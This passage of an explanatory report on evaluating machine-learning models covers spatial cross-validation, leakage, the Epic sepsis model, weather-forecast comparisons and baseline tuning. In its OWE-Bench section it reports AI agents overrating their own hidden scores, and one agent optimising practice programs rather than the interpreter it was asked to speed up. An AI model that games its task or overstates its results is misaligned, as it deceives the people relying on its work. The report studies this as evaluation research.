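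Ploton and colleagues also tested single squares after deleting every training square within a certain distance. R² was about 0.50 with no deletion, about 0.15 when the nearest training square was 50 km away, and almost zero beyond 100 km. A model can fail in distant places because the climate or terrain there differs from the training data, so they used only test squares whose conditions stayed within the range of the remaining training data.

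The satellite and climate variables seem to have given the model little information about biomass itself. A random forest that received only latitude and longitude did about as well, and Ploton and colleagues could predict a square's location from the satellite and environmental variables with a typical error of about 25 km. The model had in effect used the variables to locate each square and then predicted its biomass from that of its neighbours. It would therefore be of little use for monitoring how biomass changes over time, which others had proposed to do with similar satellite data.

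### Is the spatial score too pessimistic?

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021), Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues objected that Ploton and colleagues had measured the wrong thing. A map's accuracy is its average error over all its squares, including those close to training data. Spatial cross-validation scores only squares far from training data, where predictions tend to be worst, so it makes the whole map look less accurate than it is.

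Their preferred solution is a *probability sample*, in which every square on the map has a known, non-zero chance of being chosen for the test. The estimated error is then right on average, even if some test squares lie next to training squares and resemble them, because random selection picks near and far squares in the proportions in which they occur on the map.

To test the alternatives, they treated an existing biomass map of a large rectangle in the Amazon basin as the truth, so that they could calculate a model's real error. They trained a random forest on 500 squares from the map, calculated its error over the whole rectangle, and compared that with each validation method's estimate. They repeated this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the training squares.

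The probability sample gave the correct error on average, however the training squares were arranged. Random cross-validation was nearly right when the squares were spread evenly or at random, but underestimated the error when they were clustered. Both kinds of spatial cross-validation overestimated the error in all three cases, and the version with deletion zones, here 350 km in radius, did so severely.

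The central African figures illustrate why the two sides disagree. Suppose half of a map's squares lie next to sampled ones, with a typical error of 56.5 tonnes, and the other half lie more than 100 km away, with an error of 82. The typical error over the whole map is then √((56.5² + 82²)/2), or about 70 tonnes. The random cross-validation score of 56.5 is too low for this map, and the distant-square error of 82 is too high. Which one is closer depends on how much of the map is far from data. Field data usually come in clusters, as they did in central Africa, where random cross-validation failed.

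Wadoux and colleagues' argument is weaker when people want to use a model in a region with no data, because every square on that map is far from the data. They question whether validating a mapping model means anything apart from validating a map. It does for someone who wants to use the model elsewhere, though the relevant score is then the error in the new region.

In *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) argue that a test should be as hard as the predictions the map requires. Their procedure measures the distance from each square on the map to its nearest training point, then forms the folds so that the distances between test and training points have the same distribution. The resulting split is close to random when the data are evenly spread and closer to spatial when they are clustered.

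They reran the Amazon simulation with four patterns of training data, from random to a region entirely separate from the map. Their procedure estimated the true error well for three of the patterns. When the training data came from the separate region, every form of cross-validation, including the spatial ones, underestimated the error because the mapped area contained conditions missing from the training data. They recommend publishing predictions, and claiming the score, only for the parts of the map that resemble the training data. With that restriction, the estimates fitted the true error better. The evidence comes from one region and one type of model, and two of the three researchers had helped to develop the procedure, so tests by other groups would be useful.

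### Estimating the error at particular places

Sometimes the tester has no training data to split, for instance when a weather service buys a finished model and can test it only on its own measurements. Burt, Shen and Broderick (2024), in *Consistent Validation for Predictive Methods in Spatial Settings*, show how to use such measurements when they come from different places than those where predictions are needed. The ordinary approach averages the model's error over the measurement sites. If 90 sites in the countryside have an error of 1 degree and ten in a city have an error of 3, the average is 1.2 degrees, which is far too low an estimate for someone who needs forecasts for the city.

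Their method finds the k measurement sites nearest to each place where someone wants a prediction, averages the model's errors at those k sites, and then averages the results over all such places. For the city in the example, with k at most ten, the estimate would be 3 degrees. A small k makes the estimate noisy, because it rests on few measurements. A large k brings in sites that are too far away to be relevant. Burt and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is off by no more than

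L·ρ + Δ·√(½ ln(2/δ))·‖w‖.

Here L is the fastest rate at which the model's average error changes with distance, and ρ is the greatest distance from any place of interest to its k-th nearest measurement. Δ is the largest possible loss, and ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights that the measurements receive. If n measurements have equal weight, ‖w‖ is 1/√n and the second term is the Hoeffding margin. The first term accounts for testing in one place and predicting in another. The method picks the k that minimizes the expression. L is usually unknown, so Burt and colleagues set it to 1, which is somewhat arbitrary because L depends on the units of distance and error.

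They also prove that the estimate approaches the true error as measurements fill the area more densely, while the ordinary average may not, however many measurements there are. In an experiment with property sales, they trained a model on 40,000 flats outside London and estimated how well it would predict prices in London. The validation data included 21,179 London sales and 31,484 from elsewhere. The ordinary average made the model look substantially better than it was, while the nearest-neighbour estimate was reasonably close to the true error. The new method also did best at estimating the error of wind-speed predictions at Chicago's O'Hare airport.

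On partly simulated temperatures for the five largest American urban areas, however, the ordinary average was slightly more accurate. Errors there differed little between the cities and other places, so averaging over all 3,211 weather stations reduced the noise and added little bias. On the real temperatures, the ordinary average estimated one model's error at 0.83 °C and the new method estimated it at 0.53 °C, but nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

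The method assumes that the model's error changes gradually from place to place and that there are measurements reasonably near the places of interest. It could estimate the error in London only because London sales data were available.

### Leakage

Even a well-chosen split fails if information about the test cases reaches the model in some other way. *Leakage* occurs when a model trains on information that it would not have in use, which makes its test score too high. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes eight types of leakage in three groups.

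One group of errors occurs when the training and test data are not cleanly separated. A researcher may use the whole dataset to fill in missing values or choose the most useful variables, and split it only afterwards. Or the researcher may duplicate rare cases to balance the data before splitting it, so that copies of the same case end up in both sets.

Another group of variables reveals the answer. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. A doctor who already knows that doesn't need the prediction. Spotting such variables takes knowledge of the subject, and no automatic check will reliably find them.

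Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage more broadly than most, and also count a test set that does not represent the population the claim is about. In one study of tissue images, the same patients appeared in the training and test data although the claim concerned new patients. A study of autism left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Kapoor and Narayanan allow related cases in both the training and test data if the claim is about a population with the same kind of relation. Linnenbrink and colleagues likewise hold that the right split depends on the use.

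The 2023 survey found leakage in 294 papers from 17 fields. Kapoor and Narayanan keep a running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. As of its last update in May 2024, it has 648 papers from 30 fields, collected from 41 reviews and critiques. A single review of legal research contributed 156 of them, almost a quarter. Twenty of the 41 sources state how many papers they examined, and together they found problems in 560 of 1,014. This share can't be generalized to science as a whole, because people tend to review fields where they suspect trouble. But most reviewers read only the papers, not the code, so they probably missed some cases.

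Kapoor and Narayanan examined one field in detail, the prediction of civil wars. Four of the 12 papers they reviewed had leakage, including all those that reported a large advantage for complex machine-learning models over logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values for training and test data together, and in another, some variables were stand-ins for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression in any of the four. The original ranking came from leakage, which had helped the complex models more than the simple one. The ImageNet ranking, by contrast, stayed the same on a new test set.

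Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a *model info sheet*, with 21 questions that require them to argue that each type of leakage is absent. Researchers can still make false claims on the sheet, and checking their answers requires the code and data.

### The Epic sepsis model

Mismatched test data can have consequences outside research. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model. Epic had developed and validated it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to the Healthcare IT News article *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

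Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on their own hospital's patients from December 2018 to October 2019. Their study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), covers 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of the stays. The model's *area under the curve* (AUC) was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen stay with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

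Epic's 405,000 encounters were enough to rule out chance, so the difference must have come from what Epic measured. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explained that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise about whether and when a patient had it. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so these orders resemble the blood-pressure drugs in Kapoor and Narayanan's example. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the model's AUC in other outside tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

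Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes it as a set of decision trees that trains on each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four American health systems on 227,091 patient encounters, all from after each system had switched it on. The data were therefore split by time, and the test data came from the hospitals that would go on using the model.

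| Health system | AUC | Score above which the model catches 60% of sepsis cases | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7 to 14 percent of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. Epic's own tests of the new version at three sites had given an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures were a fair guide to performance.

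The sites still differ a great deal. At Michigan, Emory's alert threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60 percent of sepsis cases. Part of the difference in AUC may come from the patients. At Emory and MetroHealth, half of the encounters lasted no more than about five hours, and people who go home that quickly are probably easy to recognise as low risk. Wong and colleagues also followed Epic's advice and left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet (last column), so their AUC excludes some of the fastest-moving cases.

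Because sepsis is rare, even a model with a good AUC raises many false alarms. At least 74 of every 100 flagged patients never developed sepsis. Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to run its own validation. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version and that more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### AI agents that test their own work

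AI agents now build and test software and machine-learning models largely on their own, so they face the same problem as a human team. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measures how well they handle it. The benchmark has 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or making a database faster, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. An agent can test its work on provided cases, but its score depends on hidden ones. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 is an estimate of the best attainable score.

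Each of the 14 models attempted every task eight times. On the 21 tasks that allowed a comparison, their solutions scored 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the provided ones. Cole and colleagues also asked each model to forecast its hidden score from the log of its work. All 14 forecast too high, by 21 points on average. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the hidden score 80 percent of the time, but the ranges did so in only 55 percent of runs.

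The loss depended on how the hidden cases differed from the provided ones. Where both came from the same source, it averaged 10.6 points, and on five of those nine tasks it was at most 3.1. Where the hidden cases differed by design, it averaged 23.8. The two tasks with the largest losses were detecting faults in the bearings of machines that were not in the provided data and filling cloud gaps in satellite images of new regions. On these tasks the models forecast scores of 75 to 82, a loss of 15 to 18 points, but scored 24 to 33, a loss of 67 to 70.

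On the bearing task, every solution scored perfectly on the provided data, so that score could not help an agent choose between its own attempts. On most other tasks, the score on the provided data did help. Picking the attempt with the best score on the provided cases gained 6.4 points over picking one at random, about half of what a perfect choice would have gained. The 14 models also ranked nearly the same on the provided and hidden cases. The main exception was Gemini 4 Argon, which ranked fifth on the provided cases and eighth on the hidden ones.

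Cole and colleagues gave agents an extra hour on two tasks and told some of them to check each change against the provided cases. Those agents left their work unchanged more often but scored no better. In one task, GPT-6.1 Sol was asked to speed up an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, but it sped up the practice programs instead and measured its progress only on them. The gap may be a different size in everyday engineering, because Cole and colleagues rejected tasks on which leading models already scored well on the hidden cases.

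Test cases can also differ from real ones in how they describe the task. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro with 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents. In 88 percent of the real requests, the developer stated little more than the problem, as in "this crashes on empty input". Only 7 percent of the benchmark tasks were as bare. Kim and colleagues cut 381 benchmark task descriptions down to the information that real users give and had a language model rewrite them in the users' casual style. The code to repair and the tests to pass stayed the same.

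| Model | Tasks solved, original wording | Tasks solved, realistic requests | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 |

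All seven models solved fewer tasks, by 6.4 points on average. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, but the models around it scored so similarly that the change may be due to chance. Kim and colleagues then varied the information and the style separately, and found that missing information lowered success rates while style made little difference. For bug reports, stating what the software should do instead raised the success rate by about 8 points, while steps for reproducing the bug and details of the user's system had no measurable effect.

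Part of the loss may come from the flawed tests that OpenAI found in both benchmarks. A shorter request probably omits more of the details those tests require, so some sensible repairs may fail. The set-up also allowed no follow-up, whereas a real user can answer a question or correct a first attempt. None of the seven models was among the leaders on OWE-Bench, so the loss may differ for the strongest models. A company can measure the loss for the model it plans to use by testing that model on requests from its own developers and checking whether the repairs do what the developers wanted.

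## Choosing the measure of success and the method to beat

A team with test data from the right setting still has to decide how to score the method and which existing method it must beat. Either decision can reverse the conclusion about whether the method works. A standard metric may weight errors very differently from how the people who have to deal with them would, and almost any method looks good compared with a weak enough baseline.

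### A detector for a rare condition

Suppose a detector for a medical condition has a *sensitivity* of 90 percent, meaning it flags 90 percent of the people who have the condition, and a *specificity* of 90 percent, meaning it correctly clears 90 percent of the people who don't. If one person in 100 has the condition, then in a group of 10,000 the detector finds 90 of the 100 cases and raises 990 false alarms among the other 9,900 people. Only 90 of its 1,080 alarms, about 8 percent, are correct.

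The share of alarms that are right is the detector's *precision*. It depends on the *prevalence* p, the share of people who have the condition, as well as on the sensitivity s and the specificity c:

precision = s·p / (s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p)).

The same detector has a precision of 50 percent when the prevalence is 10 percent, and 90 percent when the prevalence is 50 percent. A team that tests on equal numbers of sick and healthy people and then screens the general public will therefore get far more false alarms than it expects. For a rare condition, specificity affects precision much more than sensitivity does. Raising sensitivity to 99 percent increases precision only from 8 to 9 percent, while raising specificity to 99 percent increases it to 48 percent.

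The table compares this detector with a more cautious one, with 60 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity, and with one that never raises an alarm. The F1 score, a common summary of detection performance, is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of cases found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of cases missed.

| Detector | Cases found, of 100 | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy | F1 |
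|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 90 | 990 | 8% | 90.0% | 0.15 |
| Cautious | 60 | 99 | 38% | 98.6% | 0.46 |
| Silent | 0 | 0 | none | 99.0% | 0 |

Accuracy ranks the useless silent detector first. F1 ranks the cautious one first, but it weights missed cases and false alarms equally, which few doctors would accept. If a missed case does as much harm as k false alarms, the silent detector is best when k is below about 1.7, the cautious one when k is between 1.7 and 30, and the sensitive one above that. Choosing among the three therefore requires at least a rough estimate of k, which depends on how the detector will be used.

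### What research papers report

In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) examined 200 papers published between 2017 and 2021 at leading conferences on language processing and computer vision. Of these, 195 evaluated a model. Accuracy or error rate was used in 76 papers, and F1 or similar measures of overlap in 74. While 175 papers used test data from the same distribution as the training data, only 53 used data from a different distribution (some used both). Only 31 papers reported whether differences were statistically significant, and 26 gave error bars or another measure of variation. None of the 73 papers from the main computer vision conference in the sample tested for significance.

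These figures are reasonable for papers that compare learning algorithms, and Hutchinson and colleagues accept that as a separate purpose. Their concern is the developer who reads a high score as evidence that a model is fit for use. They argue that such a reader accepts six assumptions, which are easiest to see in the case of the medical detector:

- Only consequences matter, so it is irrelevant whether patients agreed to the use of their records.
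- The detector can be judged apart from its surroundings, for instance without asking whether nurses start to ignore its alarms.
- Once the detector has made its prediction, the input no longer matters, so nobody needs separate scores for children.
- Benefits and harms fit on one numerical scale and can be averaged over people.
- All errors are equally bad.
- The test data resemble the data in use.

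Most evaluations relax only one or two of these six assumptions. A study of distribution shift, for example, drops the last but often still reports accuracy. The calculation with k drops the equality of errors but still puts missed cases and false alarms on one scale. Hutchinson and colleagues don't think evaluators can always avoid all six, and ask evaluators to state the ones they keep. Their sample is small and predates today's language-model benchmarks, so the exact shares may have changed.

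### Stable crystals

Materials scientists search for new crystals that are *stable*, which roughly means that the same atoms could not reach a lower energy by forming other known compounds. They usually check a candidate with density-functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical simulation that takes a lot of computing time. Machine-learning models can predict the energy much faster, so researchers use them to choose which candidates to simulate.

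Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark around that use in *Matbench Discovery*. Models learn from an existing database of crystals and then predict which of 215,488 new candidates are stable. Other researchers had generated these candidates by swapping elements in known crystals. According to DFT calculations, 32,942 of them (15 percent) are stable. The table lists some of the 13 models in the December 2024 version, in order of their average error in predicting how far a crystal's energy lies from the stability threshold. Errors are in electronvolts (eV) per atom.

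| Model | Average error, eV per atom | Precision of "stable" predictions | Share of stable crystals found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EquiformerV2 + DeNS | 0.036 | 77.1% | 86.4% |
| Wrenformer | 0.110 | 34.5% | 71.9% |
| CGCNN+P | 0.113 | 39.2% | 69.3% |
| BOWSR | 0.118 | 30.0% | 71.8% |
| No model (average value, random labels) | 0.124 | 15.4% | 23.2% |
| MEGNet | 0.130 | 45.2% | 58.5% |
| CGCNN | 0.138 | 43.6% | 60.5% |

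The best model leads on every measure, but the ranking of the other models depends on the measure. MEGNet and CGCNN have larger average errors than predicting the same value for every crystal would give, yet their "stable" predictions are right almost three times as often as random picks. BOWSR is an especially clear example because it uses MEGNet to predict energies and adds a search for each crystal's best arrangement of atoms. The search lowers the average error and finds about 4,400 more stable crystals, but it also produces about 32,000 more false positives, each of which would use up a simulation.

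A prediction that is 0.03 eV too low produces a false discovery if the crystal lies 0.02 eV above the threshold, while an error of 0.1 eV is harmless for a crystal 0.5 eV above it. Many candidates lie close to the threshold, and the weaker models do worst there. CGCNN+P, a version of CGCNN also trained on slightly distorted crystals, has a lower average error than the original but lower precision, because its predictions lie closer to the threshold, where small errors misclassify more crystals. Every model was also more likely to call an unstable crystal stable than to call a stable one unstable. Riebesell and colleagues suspect this is because the training database contains unusually many stable crystals.

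The number of candidates a laboratory can check also matters. If it simulates only the 10,000 that EquiformerV2 + DeNS ranks as most stable, about 97 percent are stable. CHGNet's precision over the whole test set is only 51 percent, but among its top-ranked candidates it is more precise than several models that beat it overall, so it could be the better choice for a very short search. Even these measures only approximate the real goal, because DFT is itself an approximation and some crystals that are stable according to DFT may be impossible to make. Also, only about 20,000 of the 33,000 stable candidates remain stable once the new candidates count as competitors for one another.

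### Record heat and smooth forecasts

The usual score in weather forecasting is the squared error, which favours forecasts near the middle of what might happen. Suppose a cold front may or may not arrive in time, so tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 30 or 40 degrees. A forecaster can name 35, gamble on 40, or give both values with their probabilities. The last column of the table shows the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), for which lower is also better. It is the average distance between the outcome and a value drawn at random from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two such values drawn independently. For a single-value forecast, it equals the absolute error.

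| Forecast | Average squared error | Squared error on 40-degree days only | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| 40 | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| 30 or 40, half each | 25 (for its mean) | 25 (for its mean) | 2.5 |

A forecast of 35 degrees scores well on squared error, although 35 degrees will not occur. If the local record is 38, that forecast also never warns of a record. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, blame training on squared error for the overly smooth forecasts of the first AI weather models. Scoring only the days on which the record fell has the opposite effect, because a forecast of 40 then looks perfect although it is wrong half the time. Of these three measures, only the CRPS gives the best score to the forecast that states the actual probabilities.

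These properties matter in a dispute about AI weather models. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three leading AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, a high-resolution physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Over all land data for 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi, but not Pangu-Weather, beat HRES on temperature at most forecast lengths. They then looked only at records, meaning values beyond anything in the 1979–2017 training data for that place and month. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each place and time separately. On these, HRES beat all the AI models at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models' errors also grew with the margin by which a record was broken, as if the models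 had a soft ceiling.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that the comparison mixed two kinds of forecast. The AI models, trained on squared error, estimate the average of the possible outcomes, like the forecast of 35. HRES is a single simulation of one possible outcome. ECMWF also runs an *ensemble*, a set of 50 simulations with slightly different starting points. In their data for 2022, HRES was above the ensemble average on more than 80 percent of heat records, so it had a much lower error on records than that average, although both come from the same physics.

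They compared the physics-based ensemble with two newer AI models that also produce ensembles, Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen. Depending on the forecast length, 39 to 45 percent of all heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble. The share was 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 percent for WeatherGen. The AI ensembles also had better Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based ensemble's score for records by 24 percent, and WeatherGen by 21 percent.

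Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They also selected events by the forecast instead of the outcome, and HRES still performed best. But *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) compared the same three AI models with HRES after statistically converting each single forecast into a probability forecast. GraphCast and Fuxi were then the most informative in most settings, including at record thresholds. Because the conversion uses the outcomes themselves, it measures how much information a forecast contains, which is more than a forecaster could have extracted on the day.

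The findings are compatible. A service that bases its warnings on a single GraphCast forecast would probably miss records that HRES catches. Most services issue probabilities instead, and they now have better evidence for using the AI ensembles, at least for heat. Wessel and colleagues did not test cold or wind, and they used only one year of data.

The ranking of AI and physics-based weather ensembles also depends on which temperature data they are judged against. Weather centres reconstruct past temperatures by combining observations with a model, and two standard reconstructions disagree about records. One contained 795,818 heat records in 2022 and the other 622,799, with only 317,268 in common. The AI ensembles scored better throughout when judged against the reconstruction on which developers had fine-tuned them. Against the other, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score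 for records three days ahead, but the AI ensembles scored better at three and a half days, when it is daytime over most land. Wessel and colleagues also used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, where WeatherNext 2 was better than the physics-based ensemble by 10 percent at three days and 19 percent at three and a half. But for each AI ensemble, about half of the station records were still hotter than any member had forecast, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the physics-based ensemble.

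### What forecasting centres run

Weather centres can use AI and physics-based models side by side. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), ECMWF's own AI model has been fully operational since February 2025. ECMWF then added an ensemble version, trained with a score based on the CRPS to avoid overly smooth forecasts. Lang and Magnusson report that it beat the physics-based ensemble by up to 25 percent on some upper-air measures and predicted temperature near the ground better, but the physics-based ensemble was better at wind speed near the ground when judged against station measurements. During a storm in the Alps in April 2025, both ensembles underestimated the heaviest rain, and the AI ensemble seemed to do so by more.

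On 12 May 2026, ECMWF upgraded both systems together and added AI forecasts of ocean waves and snow cover (ECMWF, 2026). It also stopped issuing HRES separately because HRES duplicated a member of the ensemble. The centre's spring newsletter (ECMWF, 2026) states that it aims to combine the strengths of the two approaches, not replace physics-based modelling. In December 2026 it began experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) reports that these match the skill of the physics-based ensemble from the second week to the sixth.

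The American weather agency, NOAA, runs a global forecasting system that pools an AI ensemble with a physics-based one. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that in early tests the pooled system consistently beat either ensemble alone. This is some evidence that the two kinds of model make different mistakes. If they do, how to combine them may matter more to a forecaster than which one is better.

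### Tuning the rival

In a fair comparison, the baseline is tuned as much as the new method. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the accuracy of each averages 80 percent across settings, with a standard deviation of one point. Researchers who try 35 settings of their own method and keep the best will get about 82 percent. If they try only one arbitrary setting of the rival, they will get 80 percent on average. The reported gain of about two points will come entirely from the extra tuning. The AlgoPerf competition limits the tuning of each optimiser for this reason.

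Recommender systems, which suggest products or films, are a well-documented example. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 neural-network methods from papers at four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. With the original code and data, they could reproduce the results of only seven. They compared these seven with simple heuristics, such as recommending the items that share the most buyers with what a user already has. They tried 35 settings for each heuristic and ran each neural method with the best settings from its own paper, on that paper's data. The heuristics often beat six of the seven. The seventh clearly beat the heuristics but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

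One of the six was Collaborative Memory Networks (CMN), published in 2018. The CMN paper included a nearest-neighbour method among its baselines, but left out one useful setting and gave no information about tuning. The table gives the *hit rate*, the share of users whose top five recommendations included one hidden item that they had really chosen.

| Dataset | CMN | Best simple personalised heuristic | The most popular items for everyone |
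|---|---|---|---|
| CiteULike-a | 80.7% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| Pinterest | 68.7% | 70.2% | 16.7% |
| Epinions | 42.0% | 38.2% | 54.3% |

On Epinions, CMN beat the personalised heuristics but lost by a wide margin to a list of popular items that is the same for every user, a baseline the original paper had not tried. A few items account for much of the activity in that dataset, so a popular item is usually a safe guess. The result also casts doubt on the metric, since a shop gains little by recommending what customers would have found anyway.

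Weak baselines can persist for years. If researchers compare each new neural method only with earlier neural methods, and the earliest ones were tested against poorly tuned baselines, a whole series of papers can report progress without outperforming the old simple method. In a follow-up study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) found that simple methods could outperform 11 of the 12 neural methods whose results were reproducible. Neither study covers the methods whose results nobody could reproduce, and both concern papers from 2015 to 2018, so they don't show how well today's recommenders would perform against simple methods.

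### The method already in use

A similar recent example with time-series data comes from weather forecasting. Weather services usually correct the output of a physics-based ensemble statistically before publishing it, because near the ground the raw forecasts tend to be biased and their spread too narrow. Wessel and colleagues therefore included a standard correction from 2005, which fits a simple regression to past forecasts and outcomes at each place. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved the CRPS for temperature by 25 percent over the raw ensemble, WeatherGen by 17 percent, and the correction alone by 14 percent.

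WeatherNext 2 therefore improves on the corrected ensemble by about 13 percent, and WeatherGen by about 3 or 4 percent. The correction also cut the share of heat records that were hotter than every ensemble member to between 9 and 16 percent, as low as for the AI models. But it did this partly by predicting records too often, and the AI models still had clearly better Brier scores for records, by about 12 and 8 percent. The stronger baseline reduced the AI models' advantage without removing it. Their advantage over the final forecasts of real weather services may be smaller still, because those services use more elaborate corrections and the judgement of meteorologists.

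Simple baselines sometimes lose to more complex models. Random forests still do well on some satellite tasks, but in *Matbench Discovery* one came last of the 13 models, with a precision of 24 percent. Riebesell and colleagues note that random forests do very well on small datasets but usually do worse than neural networks on large ones. A materials scientist can conclude from this ranking that the extra complexity of the newer models is worthwhile.

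A comparison can also be fair when some conditions differ. Researchers who want to know whether a new network design is better usually hold the training data fixed. Riebesell and colleagues instead let each model use whatever it could from the same database, including the forces on atoms, because someone looking for new crystals would do the same. Their ranking therefore can't show how much of a model's lead comes from its design and how much from its data.

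### The case for common metrics

The main argument against each paper choosing the metric that best suits its use is that results would no longer be comparable. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that researchers on recommender systems used so many different datasets, procedures and measures that it was hard to tell which method was best. Before *Matbench Discovery*, developers of crystal models each tested on their own materials, which highlighted their models' particular strengths.

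Being free to choose the measure also makes it easier to pick a flattering one after seeing the results. If a new method is no better than its rival and researchers compare them on ten unrelated measures, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is 40 percent. Real measures overlap, so the real chance would be lower, but a reader who sees only the chosen measure cannot correct for the others. A custom measure can also mislead unintentionally, as Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis did.

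Common metrics, however, give researchers a fixed target to optimise. Riebesell and colleagues warn that developers can raise a model's rank on their leaderboard by giving more weight to energies than to forces during training, which may make the model worse for other purposes. Hutchinson and colleagues recommend using summary measures such as F1 and the area under the curve mainly to compare algorithms, and having application developers report precision and sensitivity together at several thresholds.

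A field's shared measure can also fit a particular use. *Matbench Discovery*, for example, ranks models on how well they identify stable crystals. A team with an unusual use can protect itself by writing down its metric, baseline and tuning budget before it sees any scores, and by also reporting the field's usual metric. Wessel and colleagues did part of this by basing their extreme-heat thresholds on the 1979–2017 climate rather than on the forecasts or outcomes of 2022. If the team also publishes each prediction with its outcome, readers who weigh errors differently can calculate their own scores.

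## Testing in real use

A method can do well on suitable test data, by the right metric and against a well-tuned baseline, and still fail once people use it. Users have to decide what to type into it, notice its answer and act on it, and a test set doesn't measure any of these steps. In a *field trial*, the intended users work with the method and researchers measure the outcome, ideally against a randomly chosen comparison group. Trials are slow and expensive, so teams usually run cheaper tests first.

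### From past records to routine use

| Stage | What the team does | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Runs the method on past records with known outcomes | Whether it would have flagged the cases that turned out to matter | How people would have reacted to it |
| Silent running | Runs it on live cases beside current practice, without showing anyone the output | Whether it works on current data, before anyone knows the outcome | Whether its output improves decisions |
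| Staged rollout | Gives it to some sites first and others later | Practical problems, and changes in results at the early sites | The method's own effect, if the early sites were different to begin with |
| Randomised trial | Lets chance decide who gets it | Its average effect on those users at that time | Its effect elsewhere, or the effect of a later version |
| Monitoring after launch | Tracks errors and outcomes for as long as people use it | Rare failures, changes over time and the effects of updates | What would have happened without it |

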